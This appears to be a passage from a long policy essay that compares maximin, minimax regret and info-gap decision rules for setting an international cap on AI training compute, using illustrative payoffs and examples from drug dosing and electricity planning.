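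Sunstein also points out that a society facing many possible catastrophes could spend everything it has on eliminating one of them and have nothing left for more likely hazards. He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the options' possible gains do not differ hugely, and following the rule does not cause extremely significant losses.

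### Whether a compute cap qualifies

A compute cap nearly meets the condition about probabilities. Sunstein says that knowing only that a probability lies between 1 and 99 per cent is close to pure uncertainty. Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, though not of the onset itself, cover an even wider range.

Whether the worst case is bad enough to justify maximin depends on the danger. Human extinction clearly is, while a rise in computer crime might not be. This is one reason a cap aimed at superintelligence is easier to defend with maximin than one aimed at misuse.

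The condition about what the regulator gives up is the hardest to meet. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety, and he asks regulators to consider the best cases too, which may include miracles. Scher and colleagues would limit the loss by letting people keep using existing models and exempting specialized systems such as self-driving cars. But they acknowledge that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, possibly for decades. Nobody could say they care "very little" about these losses, so a cap fails Rawls's version of the condition. It may still meet Sunstein's, which requires only that the losses not be extremely significant, and he accepts strong protective measures against an AI catastrophe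 where waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

Rawls's condition can also be met if an outcome is so bad that no gain can outweigh it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Aldred that some outcomes are this bad. Someone who thinks this about extinction can ignore the size of the forgone benefits, but cannot use a harm ratio, which states how much benefit would compensate for a given harm. Sunstein's test requires at least a rough comparison of that kind, so it uses the information about size that maximin leaves out. In the illustrative model, his test favors a low cap much more strongly at a ratio of 50 than at 1.1, whereas maximin gives 24 at both.

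### How low the onset might be

Maximin sets the cap at the lowest onset anyone considers plausible, so a single pessimist can lower it. For example, a commenter on MIRI's essay thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. If the plausible range in the illustrative model started there, a cap of 10^24 FLOP could have a payoff as low as −20, while a cap of 10^20 FLOP would give up four orders of magnitude of compute and have a payoff of −4 whatever happened. Maximin would therefore set the cap at 10^20 FLOP.

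No government could enforce that cap, and enforcement would start to fail at limits well above it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as a threshold falls. Satellites can reliably spot a site with the power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, largely by its cooling equipment, but a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. Running at full speed, those 100 chips could reach even MIRI's limit in about four months.

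Gardiner would exclude unrealistic threats, but Sunstein notes that anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must already know something about its probability. The philosopher David Resnik's standard of plausibility, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, avoids this problem. Under it, a threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as precedent or coherence with what is known, even if it seems very unlikely.

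By that standard, an onset of danger at 10^20 FLOP is hard to dismiss. If danger began at 10^24 FLOP today and the compute needed fell threefold a year, the onset would reach 10^20 in a little over eight years, well within the possible life of MIRI's agreement. Scher and colleagues also warn that methods other than deep learning might need far less compute. One could rule out such a low onset only if the research restrictions they propose worked.

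The commenter's more practical answer was to build a plan that does not depend on enforcing such a limit. Decision makers would then compare only the caps they could enforce. If, for example, the lowest of these were 22 and danger could still begin at 20, maximin would give 22 in the base case. In the step variant with D at 10, however, every enforceable cap could lead to the same loss, so maximin would give 29, which allows the most benefit before the disaster. Including one very low possible onset can therefore make maximin an argument against having a cap at all, rather than for the strictest one.

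### Catastrophe on both sides

The illustrative model treats a cap of 24 as safe, with a payoff of 0 at every onset. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) rejects the idea that a halt is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that superintelligence might cure. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, rather than to Russian roulette.

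In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence could extend that to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. This model offers only a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows safety to improve with time, some delay is often worthwhile, but usually only a few years. He also counts only people who are already alive. In an earlier paper, Bostrom (2003) argued that for a standard utilitarian, who counts future generations too, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

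Bostrom's calculation uses expected value, and maximin still favors not launching. The worst result of launching is that everyone dies at once, while without a launch people live another 40 years on average. But maximin was reasonable only on the premise that a halt gives up little, and the forgone cures undermine that premise.

Maximin would favor a higher cap only if a low one could cause a disaster of its own. A low cap might drive a government to build superintelligence in secret, with fewer precautions. Or the agreement might collapse after chips had accumulated for years, letting developers jump far beyond the old frontier in one step. Suppose, again only for illustration, that nobody can rule out a secret programme with a payoff of −10 under any cap below 26. The worst payoff for a cap of 26 is still −8, so maximin now selects 26. If the secret programme's payoff were −7, maximin would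 again select a lower cap.

Defenders of precaution can reply that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The strength of that reply depends on the evidence in the particular case. A government that would build superintelligence in secret under a cap might build it openly without one, in which case the cap would have failed to prevent a disaster but not caused it. The cap makes matters worse only if it causes a disaster that would not otherwise have happened, or makes one more severe. Bostrom warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

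Scher and colleagues propose chip tracking and inspections to keep covert projects from succeeding, but they concede that these might fail. Leaders might then have to choose between keeping the agreement while someone secretly builds superintelligence and ending it to build superintelligence themselves. If either course could end in extinction, their worst outcomes are the same, so maximin ranks them equally. Leaders would have to judge which course made extinction less likely.

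## Minimax regret: limiting how wrong the cap can turn out to be

Maximin gives a cap of 24 but doesn't account for what the world would lose if 24 turned out to be far too low. Minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1951, includes this loss. An option's regret in a given state of the world is the gap between what it yields and what the best available option would have yielded. The rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

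Regret is the payoff of the best cap, given where danger begins, minus the payoff of the cap chosen. In the illustrative model, whose numbers are not estimates, a cap of 24 always has a payoff of 0. If danger begins at 29, a cap of 29 would have yielded 5, so the cap of 24 has a regret of 5.

### Deriving the cap

The ideal cap equals the onset, t, and has a payoff of t − 24. A cap c below the onset loses one unit of benefit for each order of magnitude it falls short, so its regret is t − c. A cap above the onset gains one unit and loses five for each order of magnitude it overshoots, so its regret is 4 × (c − t).

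| Cap | Onset 24 | Onset 25 | Onset 26 | Onset 27 | Onset 28 | Onset 29 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 25 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 26 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 27 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 28 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| 29 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 20 |

A cap can be too low by the most if danger begins at 29, with a regret of 29 − c. It can be too high by the most if danger begins at 24, with a regret of 4 × (c − 24). Raising the cap shrinks the first number and increases the second, so the larger of them is smallest where they are equal:

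29 − c = 4 × (c − 24).

The solution is a cap of 25, where the largest regret is 4. The largest regret rises to 4.1 at a cap of 24.9 and to 4.4 at a cap of 25.1.

For a plausible range from L to H and a harm ratio of k, the same equation gives

c = L + (H − L) ÷ k,

or the lowest onset plus the width of the range divided by the harm ratio. This holds for any ratio above 1. At a ratio of 1.1 the cap is 28.5, at 2 it is 26.5 and at 50 it is 24.1, whereas maximin gives 24 at all of these ratios. At a ratio of 1,000, minimax regret allows only about 1 per cent more compute than maximin does. People who have human extinction in mind, and therefore use a very high ratio, will get almost the same ceiling from either rule.

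Unlike maximin, minimax regret requires the parties to agree at least roughly on a harm ratio. Regret is a difference between outcomes, so they need a common scale for benefit and harm.

### When crossing the line does all the damage

In the step variant, crossing the onset causes a fixed loss D. The worst case for any cap above 24 is that danger begins just below the cap, because a slightly lower cap would have avoided the whole loss and kept nearly all the benefit. The regret is then almost exactly D. A cap of 24 can't cross the onset, and its regret is at most 5. If D is more than 5, minimax regret therefore gives 24, as maximin does.

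The two rules still rank the alternatives differently if negotiators can't agree on 24. With D at 10, maximin ranks a cap of 29 above a compromise at 25. Minimax regret ranks them equally, because both have a largest regret of 10.

If D is less than 5, every cap from 29 − D to 29 has a largest regret of D, and the rule does not choose among them. With D at 4, the tie runs from 25 to 29. A cap of 25 is clearly a mistake, because a cap of 29 does at least as well wherever danger begins, and better if it begins below 25 or exactly at 29. The economist Manski (2026) writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that decision theorists agree nobody should choose an option when another does at least as well in every case and better in some. That principle rules out 25 but leaves almost four orders of magnitude undecided.

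### Losses that no cap could prevent

Maximin can lead to a poor choice when one scenario is terrible under every option. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) discusses this problem in British energy planning. Suppose planners are deciding how many power stations to build, and in one scenario the country must also pay for a hydrogen network to heat homes. Total cost is highest in that scenario, so a planner who minimizes the worst cost will choose the number of stations that suits it best, even if the number makes almost no difference there and a great deal of difference in other scenarios. Regret removes the cost of the hydrogen network from the comparison, because the planner would have paid it under every option.

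The same thing can happen in the illustrative model. Suppose a world in which danger begins at 29 is also 30 units worse off for reasons unrelated to the cap. The worst payoff for every cap now comes from that world, where a higher cap does better, so maximin gives 29. The regrets don't change, so minimax regret still gives 25.

Minimax regret also avoids the cap of 29 that maximin gave in the step variant when danger could begin at 20 but governments could enforce nothing below 22. With D at 10, it gives 22, the strictest enforceable cap. The largest regret at 22 is 7, the benefit given up relative to 29. Any higher cap has a largest regret of 10, because danger might begin between 22 and that cap.

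Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs between 0 and 1. Minimizing the worst cost (maximin) led to an average cost of 0.343, and minimizing the largest regret led to 0.329. Minimax regret's advantage is small, but it supports the view that maximin is often needlessly pessimistic.

### Choosing a drug dose

Doctors face a similar problem when they choose a dose. A higher dose makes a drug more likely to work and more likely to cause side effects, and nobody knows exactly where either effect sets in. Manski (2023), in *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage*, applies minimax regret to this choice. Large trials of cancer drugs usually compare a single dose, often the highest that patients can tolerate, with a placebo or an existing treatment, leaving lower doses untested. Some modelling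 suggests that doctors could halve the doses used in recent immunotherapy trials without making the drugs less effective.

Manski assumes that each patient has one threshold dose that prevents the disease and another that triggers side effects. Nobody can observe these thresholds directly. But if more of the drug can only increase both effects, the results for tested doses bound the results for untested ones.

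His numerical example has three possible doses: none, a middle dose and a full dose. A patient with neither disease nor side effects scores 1, one with only side effects scores 0.75, one with only the disease scores 0.25, and one with both scores 0. In the trial, patients averaged 0.44 without the drug and 0.65 with the full dose. The untested middle dose could average anything from 0.27 to 0.81.

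A clinician has to pick one dose for one patient. The full dose could be up to 0.17 worse than the middle dose, while the middle dose could be up to 0.38 worse than the full dose, so minimax regret favors the full dose. If the full dose has a cost equivalent to 0.30 on the same scale and the middle dose is free, minimax regret favors the middle dose, even though no trial has tested it.

A public-health planner with many patients can also divide them between doses. In the example without treatment costs, a planner using minimax regret would give the middle dose to 31 per cent of patients and the full dose to 69 per cent. The 69 per cent each lose 0.17 if the middle dose is as good as it could be, and the 31 per cent each lose 0.38 if it is as bad as it could be. The average loss across all patients is about 0.12 in both cases, which is less than the clinician's 0.17. A maximin planner would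 give nobody the middle dose, because it might be worse than the full one.

Splitting limits the error for the group as a whole, but it gives some patients an inferior treatment. Manski generated the trial results from a made-up population in which the middle dose's true average is 0.54, so in his example those patients make up nearly a third of the total.

### Dividing the world between two caps

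Governments could in principle do the same with compute, holding some developers to a low cap and giving others a high one. The simple splitting formula in Manski's lecture series *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023) requires that one person's treatment not affect anyone else's outcome, that the population be large, and that total welfare be the average of individual welfare.

Even if AI met these conditions, splitting would gain nothing in the base case. Suppose a fifth of developers could train up to 10^29 FLOP while the rest had to stop at 10^24, and each developer's models helped or harmed only its own users. If danger begins at 10^24, a fifth of the world has a regret of 20, for an average of 4. If danger begins at 10^29, four-fifths of the world has a regret of 5, and the average is again 4. A single cap of 10^25 has the same maximum regret of 4. In the dosage example, the middle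 option was the one with unknown effects, but here governments can directly adopt a compromise cap between 10^24 and 10^29.

AI probably violates the condition about other people's outcomes, at least for the worst dangers. Suppose half of developers could train up to 10^29 FLOP, the other half were capped at 10^24, and crossing the onset anywhere would cause a loss of 10 units for the whole world. The lower cap would protect nobody from that loss. If the developers with the higher cap crossed the onset, the world would get half the benefit and the entire loss, for a payoff of 2.5 − 10 = −7.5. A universal cap of 10^29 would yield −5, and a universal cap of 10^24 would yield 0. Developers can also copy a model and offer it worldwide, so the benefits might reach everyone too, and then the split would have the same effect as a universal cap of 10^29.

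Manski notes that splitting has another drawback, since it treats people with the same condition differently. He finds that a planner who minds this enough may prefer a single treatment for everyone. States would probably mind unequal caps more than patients mind unequal treatment, because states with the lower cap would fall behind their rivals.

Manski also considers splitting over time, in which a planner divides the first group of patients between treatments, observes the results and applies minimax regret afresh to the next group. A treaty could review its cap in the same way. If a few years at a cap of 25 convinced everyone that danger begins above 25, the new range of 25 to 29 would give a cap of 25.8. Further safe periods would give 26.4 and then 27.0. Each review would close a fifth of the remaining gap to 29, so if danger began below 29, the cap would eventually pass that point.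 In the base case, the overshoot would be less than one order of magnitude. In the step variant with D at 10, the rule keeps the cap at 24, so there would be no evidence from higher caps.

This schedule also assumes that if a period at 25 is safe, 25 will still be safe in the next period. Better algorithms could lower the onset in the meantime, so each review might have to lower the bottom of the range instead of raising it.

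### Who chooses the ends of the range

Of the onsets that the parties consider plausible, only the lowest and highest affect the cap. Raising the top of the range from 29 to 30 raises the cap by 0.2, to 25.2. Raising the bottom from 24 to 25 raises it by 0.8, to 25.8. If one party persuades the others to lower the bottom by one order of magnitude, its opponents have to raise the top by four orders of magnitude to restore the original cap. The imbalance grows with the harm ratio. At a ratio of 50, a change to the bottom moves the cap 49 times as much as the same change to the top.

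We can use this to work out which ranges would justify the existing proposals. If the top of the range is 10^29 FLOP and the harm ratio is 5, minimax regret gives MIRI's cap of 10^24 if danger could begin as low as about 6 × 10^22. It gives Aguirre's 10^27 only if we rule out danger beginning below about 3 × 10^26. If the bottom is 10^20, as the commenter on MIRI's essay suggested, the cap is about 6 × 10^21, which is about sixty times the maximin cap but still below the level at which MIRI would start monitoring.

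British electricity planning shows the same dependence. Each year the system operator recommends how much generating capacity to buy for a future winter, weighing the risk of blackouts against the cost of unneeded capacity. For the winter of 2019–20, it considered 19 scenarios and used minimax regret, which planners also call "least worst regret", to recommend 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary showed that the two most extreme scenarios alone determined this figure. The operator could have rewritten the other 17 without changing the recommendation, as long as none of them became more extreme than those two.

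They prove that two scenarios are always enough when a planner chooses a single quantity, such as a capacity or a cap, provided the regrets have a suitable shape, such as falling and then rising as the quantity increases, as they do in the base case. The planner then has to defend the choice of extreme scenarios instead of a set of probabilities, and that choice may be just as arbitrary. The operator later tested its scenarios more thoroughly, and its 2017 recommendation held up. In 2021, a government-appointed expert panel was still concerned about how extreme the two decisive scenarios were.

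Anderson and Zachary suggest letting planners say that an extreme scenario is no more likely than a related ordinary one, without giving either a probability. Suppose the parties to a compute treaty agreed that danger was no more likely to begin at 24 than at 25, and no more likely to begin at 29 than at 28. If danger could begin only at whole numbers, the cap that minimizes the largest expected regret would be 25.3. That cap would depend on the regrets at 25 and 28 as well as those at the ends of the range.

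Manski thinks the list of possible states is subjective but need not be arbitrary, because researchers can base it on plausible theory and data. That standard is reasonable for electricity, where planners have records of past winters and demand. For AI, theory and data give little indication of where danger begins, so negotiators would probably settle the ends of the range partly by bargaining.

### Caps that nobody would choose

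Suppose the negotiators agree early on that they will not accept any cap above 27. This ought to make no difference, since the rule had given 25. But if danger begins at 29, the best available cap is now 27, so a low cap gives up less by comparison. Its largest regret from being too low falls from 29 − c to 27 − c, and the equation becomes

27 − c = 4 × (c − 24).

The cap falls to 24.6, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The negotiators have cut the permitted compute by 60 per cent by ruling out ceilings they would not have chosen anyway.

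When there are only two caps to choose from, the lower one always has the smaller maximum regret at a harm ratio of 5. For example, choosing 25 over 24 risks a regret of 4, while choosing 24 over 25 risks a regret of only 1. Negotiators who compared the caps two at a time would therefore end up at 24, while those who considered the whole range would choose 25.

Minimax regret easily violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding or removing an option should not change the choice unless that option is the one chosen. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player who is indifferent between three actions until one is removed, after which she strictly prefers one of the remaining two. Anderson and Zachary give an example of circular preferences. When only two options are available at a time, the rule ranks y above x, z above y, and x above z.

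It also leaves the rule open to manipulation. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one in some scenario, adding a suitable extra option can make it the minimax-regret choice. In the whole-number version of the illustrative model, suppose a lobbyist who wants a cap of 27 proposes a project with a payoff of 23 if danger begins at 27 and −20 otherwise. The project's largest regret is 25, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But adding it means that every cap falls far short of the best available payoff if danger begins at 27. The largest regret is then 20 for a cap of 27 and 22 for a cap of 25, so the rule switches to 27.

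An extra option cannot change the answer if an existing one does better in every state, according to *Maximin Safety* (2015). For example, adding a cap of 32 has no effect when danger begins at 29 at the latest. To change the answer, the extra option must be the best one in at least one plausible state. In treaty talks, this would give countries that want a high ceiling a reason to keep even higher ones on the agenda, and give their opponents a reason to get those higher ceilings ruled out early.

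Deciding related questions separately can cause a similar problem. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner considers two identical projects, each of which costs 3 in one scenario and avoids a cost of 4 in the other. A planner using minimax regret builds both if the projects are judged one at a time, but only one if they are judged together. MIRI's agreement contains separate limits for training and post-training, so states that applied minimax regret to each limit in turn might end up with a different pair of limits than if they had considered both together.

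A better formula for combining regrets will not fix this. Anderson and Zachary prove that any rule that combines regrets in a smooth and sensible way and satisfies the independence principle is equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. They suggest measuring each option against the median option instead of the best one, since an extreme proposal has less influence on a median. On the whole-number table, this version gives a cap of 26, but 25 if caps of 28 and 29 are unavailable, so the result still depends on which caps are available.

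The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the menu objection in 1954. Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that it is not a sound reason to dismiss the rule. In his lectures, he explains that he gives such principles little weight because they test whether a person's choices across many hypothetical problems are consistent, not whether any of those choices is good.

This reply works better for a doctor, who usually has a fixed list of treatments, than for negotiators, who decide which caps are available and can use that power to change the result. Negotiators could avoid the problem by measuring regret against every cap in the plausible range, including those that no government would sign. The cap would then be 25 whatever the negotiators had ruled out, provided 25 itself was acceptable. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz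 and Manski, 2026) uses a similar standard for medical decisions, comparing each choice with the ideal decision rather than with the best decision that institutions would allow.

### The probabilities behind the answer

The expected-value method also gives a cap of 25 under a uniform distribution from 24 to 29. In the base case, the two methods agree for every range and every harm ratio k above 1, because both put the cap 1/k of the way up the range.

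The same match appears in the newsvendor problem, a standard model in which a seller must order newspapers before knowing the demand. If demand will be between 24 and 29 bundles, each missed sale costs 1 and each unsold bundle costs 4, then an order of 25 minimizes the largest regret. It is also the best order if all levels of demand in that range are equally likely. Perakis and Roels (2008), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information*, derive the orders that minimize the largest regret for sellers who know a little more, such as the mean or variance of demand.

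In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, Manski (2024) considers a planner who knows how good the current policy is but knows only an upper and a lower bound for a proposed replacement. He finds that a planner using minimax regret makes the same choice as a Bayesian who expects the replacement to land halfway between the bounds. A planner using maximin always keeps the current policy, because the replacement's lower bound is worse than the current policy.

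The cap does not reveal which probabilities someone holds, so a Bayesian cannot infer from it that minimax regret tacitly assumes a uniform distribution, which would make the rule as arbitrary as the default probabilities it was supposed to replace. Expected value gives a cap of 25 under any smooth distribution whose 20th percentile is 25. A cap of 25 is even compatible with a one-in-five chance that danger begins at 24 and a four-in-five chance that it begins at 29, though under those odds every cap has the same expected payoff.

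The match also depends on benefit and harm rising linearly. In the step variant with D at 4, the uniform distribution gives 29, while 25 and 29 tie under minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options in which no set of probabilities would lead to the minimax-regret choice.

The choice of scale still matters. If each additional FLOP, instead of each additional power of ten, brought the same benefit and, above the onset, did the same harm, minimax regret would give a cap of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. A uniform distribution over the FLOP count gave the same cap, but that result depended on a choice about how to represent ignorance. The minimax regret result depends on how the value of AI grows with compute, which researchers can at least look for evidence on.

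The two methods respond differently to new evidence. Suppose new research gave a 90 per cent chance that danger begins between 26 and 27, spread evenly, with 5 per cent on either side. Expected value would then give a cap of about 26.2. Minimax regret would still give 25 as long as nobody would rule out 24 or 29. Ignoring the new evidence may be acceptable when the parties do not trust one another's probabilities, but it would be wasteful if they all believed the research.

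### Manski's case for the rule

Manski has used minimax regret for problems from tuberculosis testing to climate policy. His main argument is that a choice whose largest regret is small will be close to the best choice whatever the truth turns out to be. Dominitz and Manski repeat this argument in their July 2026 draft. In the illustrative model, a cap of 25 is never more than 4 units worse than the ideal cap, while a cap of 24 could be up to 5 units worse and a cap of 27 up to 12. The largest regret therefore also measures how much the decision maker could lose by not knowing the ideal cap. If research narrowed the plausible range from 24–29 to 25–28, the largest regret would fall from 4 to 2.4.

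A cap that is "close to the best" can still allow severe harm. With a cap of 25 and an onset of 24, the world is 4 units worse off than it could have been, and those units might stand for deaths. The rule treats a unit of forgone benefit and a unit of harm as equally bad. Someone who thinks causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent an equal loss would have to account for that in the harm ratio.

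Manski also compares the rule with what researchers usually do when the evidence fits several theories. Many pick the simplest theory and act as if it were true, but he knows of no good reason to think simpler theories are more likely to be correct. Others use a statistical test. Medical researchers conventionally accept a 5 per cent chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of missing one that is better. These percentages don't reflect how much harm either mistake would do. When a decision relies on sample data, the regret from choosing between two treatments is the probability of choosing the wrong one multiplied by the resulting loss, so a more harmful mistake counts for more.

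The same criticism would apply to a government that refused to limit training until someone had proved that a particular amount of compute was dangerous. It would be guarding against an unnecessary cap much more carefully than against a catastrophe, without comparing the two losses. A government that demanded proof of safety would have the opposite bias.

Manski accepts that the method covers only the possibilities the decision maker has thought to list. He also accepts that when no option is best in every possible state, nobody can show that a policy is optimal, only that it is reasonable. A government that trusted a single forecast of where danger begins could claim to have found the optimal cap, but he regards such claims as fragile.

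## Info-gap robustness: how wrong an estimate can be before the cap fails

A government with a single forecast of where danger begins can ask how wrong that forecast could be before the cap stops giving an acceptable result. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, built info-gap decision theory around that question. An "info-gap" is the difference between what decision makers know and what they need to know to decide reliably.

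The method uses satisficing, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, which means looking for an option that meets a set requirement rather than for the best outcome. Ben-Haim (2016) argues in *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* that choosing the option a model predicts will do best works well only when the model is good. If the model may have major flaws, he would choose the option that can tolerate the largest error and still meet the requirement.

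### An estimate, its error bands and a requirement

An info-gap analysis has three parts:

- a best estimate of the unknown quantity
- a family of error bands around the estimate, each containing all the narrower ones. The narrowest contains only the estimate, and there is usually no widest band.
- a requirement, which is the worst outcome the decision maker will accept.

The robustness of a compute cap c, given a required payoff r, is the largest α for which the payoff is at least r whenever the danger onset is within α of the estimate. Calculating it doesn't require a judgment about how large the error in the estimate is likely to be.

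Ben-Haim gives the example of an engineer who drills a hole in a plate and must decide whether to polish it. Stress builds up at the edge of a hole, and the engineer's model predicts a stress factor of 2.0 without polishing and 2.9 with it. But drilling leaves blemishes, which make the shape of an unpolished hole less certain. Which design is more robust depends on how much stress the engineer can accept. If the factor has to stay below 3.3, the unpolished hole tolerates more error. If the engineer can accept a higher factor, the polished hole does.

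### The most robust cap

Suppose that in the illustrative model, whose numbers are not estimates of anything real, the best estimate of the danger onset is 27. With an error of up to α orders of magnitude, danger could begin anywhere from 27 − α to 27 + α. An onset above the estimate never lowers the payoff, so the worst case is 27 − α. If the cap is above that point, the payoff is

(c − 24) − 5 × (c − 27 + α).

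Setting this equal to r and solving for α gives

robustness = 27 − c + (c − 24 − r) ÷ 5.

The formula applies only to caps that can deliver r, which means c − 24 must be at least r. The first part, 27 − c, is the distance from the cap to the estimate. The second part is slack, because any benefit beyond r can offset some harm before the payoff drops below the requirement.

| Cap | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
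|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | cannot deliver | cannot deliver | cannot deliver |
| 25 | 2.2 | 2 | cannot deliver | cannot deliver |
| 26 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 | cannot deliver |
| 27 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 28 | fails at the estimate | fails at the estimate | fails at the estimate | fails at the estimate |

The most robust cap is always the lowest one that delivers the required payoff r, and each extra unit of required payoff reduces the error that cap can tolerate by one order of magnitude. A government that requires no benefit beyond what 10^24 FLOP allows would choose a cap of 10^24, which tolerates an error of three orders of magnitude. One that requires a payoff of 1 would choose 10^25, which tolerates two orders, and one that requires 2 would choose 10^26, which tolerates one.

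An official who trusted the estimate would set the cap at 27 and expect a payoff of 3. That cap has no robustness for a requirement of 3, since the payoff falls short if danger begins even slightly below 27. Ben-Haim calls this "zeroing" and says that no option has any robustness for exactly the outcome the model predicts. Caps below the estimate are an exception. They have a margin that the options in Ben-Haim's diagrams lack, because the onset of danger doesn't affect the payoff until it falls below the cap. A cap of 25, for example, has a predicted payoff of 1 and still delivers 1 if danger begins two orders of magnitude lower than expected.

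Info-gap theory also measures opportuneness, the smallest error in the estimate that would make a hoped-for outcome possible. In *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011), it is the smallest error in the assumed flow of a pollutant that would leave a chance of meeting a limit on its concentration. With an estimate of 27, a cap of 28 has a predicted payoff of −1 but would yield 4 if danger began one order of magnitude higher than expected, while a cap of 25 can never yield more than 1. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, suggests using opportuneness to choose between equally robust options, and notes that analysts of technological safety mostly look at robustness.

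### Why the harm ratio drops out

At a harm ratio of k, the slack in the formula is divided by k instead of 5. Raising the cap by one order then reduces the distance by one order and adds 1/k in slack, so robustness falls at any ratio above 1. The lowest cap that delivers r therefore stays the most robust. Changing the estimate doesn't change the ranking. If the estimate falls from 27 to 26, every cap loses one order of robustness, so 24 tolerates two orders, 25 tolerates one when r is 1, and 26 tolerates none when r is 2.

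The cap depends only on the required benefit, which could help parties who disagree about how bad the danger is. Under minimax regret, governments with harm ratios of 5 and 1,000 would get different caps, but info-gap would give them the same cap if they required the same benefit.

The drawback is that the method ignores how badly a cap fails. If the requirement is 1, payoffs of 0.9 and −9 both count as failures. In the step variant, info-gap still gives a cap of 25 when the fixed loss D is 10 and r is 1, although maximin and minimax regret both give 24. If danger began just below 25, the payoff would be −9. Someone worried about extinction could reasonably reject a rule that treats this like a small shortfall in benefit.

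The method can combine several requirements, as Ben-Haim (2010) says in *Frequently Asked Questions about info-gap decision theory*, but adding one that limits the loss would change nothing here, because a payoff of at least 1 already satisfies it. The only way to get more protection is to require less benefit.

### Whether info-gap is maximin in disguise

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has been the theory's most persistent critic. He began a campaign against its use in Australia at the end of 2006 and calls it a "voodoo decision theory". According to Sniedovich (2022), Ben-Haim attended two of his lectures on the theory's flaws in 2007.

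One of Sniedovich's objections is that info-gap is a case of maximin. He proves this in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) by letting the decision maker choose a band as well as an option. Nature then picks the worst value inside the band. The decision maker scores the size of the band if the requirement still holds at that value, and zero if it doesn't.

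Suppose the requirement is 1 and the estimate is 27. A cap of 25 with a band of 2 scores 2, because the payoff is still 1 if danger begins at 25. With a band of 2.1, danger could begin at 24.9. The payoff would then be 0.5, below the requirement, so the score would be zero. No other cap can score as much as 2, so maximin picks a cap of 25 and a band of 2, as info-gap does. A later paper, *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2010), adds that the robustness measure is equivalent to an established one, the radius of stability.

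Ben-Haim concedes that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice by attributing suitable beliefs to the person who made it. For example, a government that picks 25 could be described as using maximin and being sure that danger cannot begin below 25. But he argues that a real government can't adjust its beliefs to make the answer acceptable. Suppose it thinks danger might begin at 24 and needs a payoff of 1. Maximin leads it to choose 24, which yields nothing, whereas info-gap leads it to choose 25, which meets that requirement if danger begins at 25 or above.

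Sniedovich's proof is sound, and it undermines the claim in Ben-Haim's 2006 book that info-gap is "radically different" from all current theories of decision under uncertainty. But the proof replaces the payoff with a new score, the amount of error tolerated. Maximin applied to the original payoffs still gives 24. Governments would therefore still have a real choice between the two methods, since maximin requires them to name the lowest onset they consider plausible and info-gap requires them to name the minimum benefit they need.

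### Searching near a poor estimate

Sniedovich's other main objection is more damaging. Info-gap is meant for cases where the estimate may be badly wrong, yet it measures robustness outward from that estimate and stops at the first failure. Sniedovich proves that the result doesn't depend on how far the range of possibilities extends beyond that point. With a requirement of 1 and an estimate of 27, a cap of 25 has a robustness of 2 whether danger could begin as low as 24 or as low as 20. He concludes that the method ignores severe uncertainty.

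Sniedovich gives the example of an investor who divides money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10 per unit invested. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, info-gap puts 60 per cent in the first asset. If they are 20 and 20, it puts half in each. By shifting the estimates while keeping their sum at 30, he can make the share info-gap recommends for the first asset anything from zero to 100 per cent. The portfolio is therefore little better than a guess if the estimates are little better than guesses. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, on his website, he describes the method as taking in a rumour and producing a robust decision.

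Ben-Haim replies that the analysis isn't local, since the bands keep widening, usually without limit. He says that Sniedovich misses the point, which is to find out how much error a decision can tolerate when nobody knows the maximum error. The analyst has to judge whether the robustness is large enough to justify confidence over a wide area or so small that it justifies confidence only near the estimate. Ben-Haim accepts that a change in the best guess will usually change the decision.

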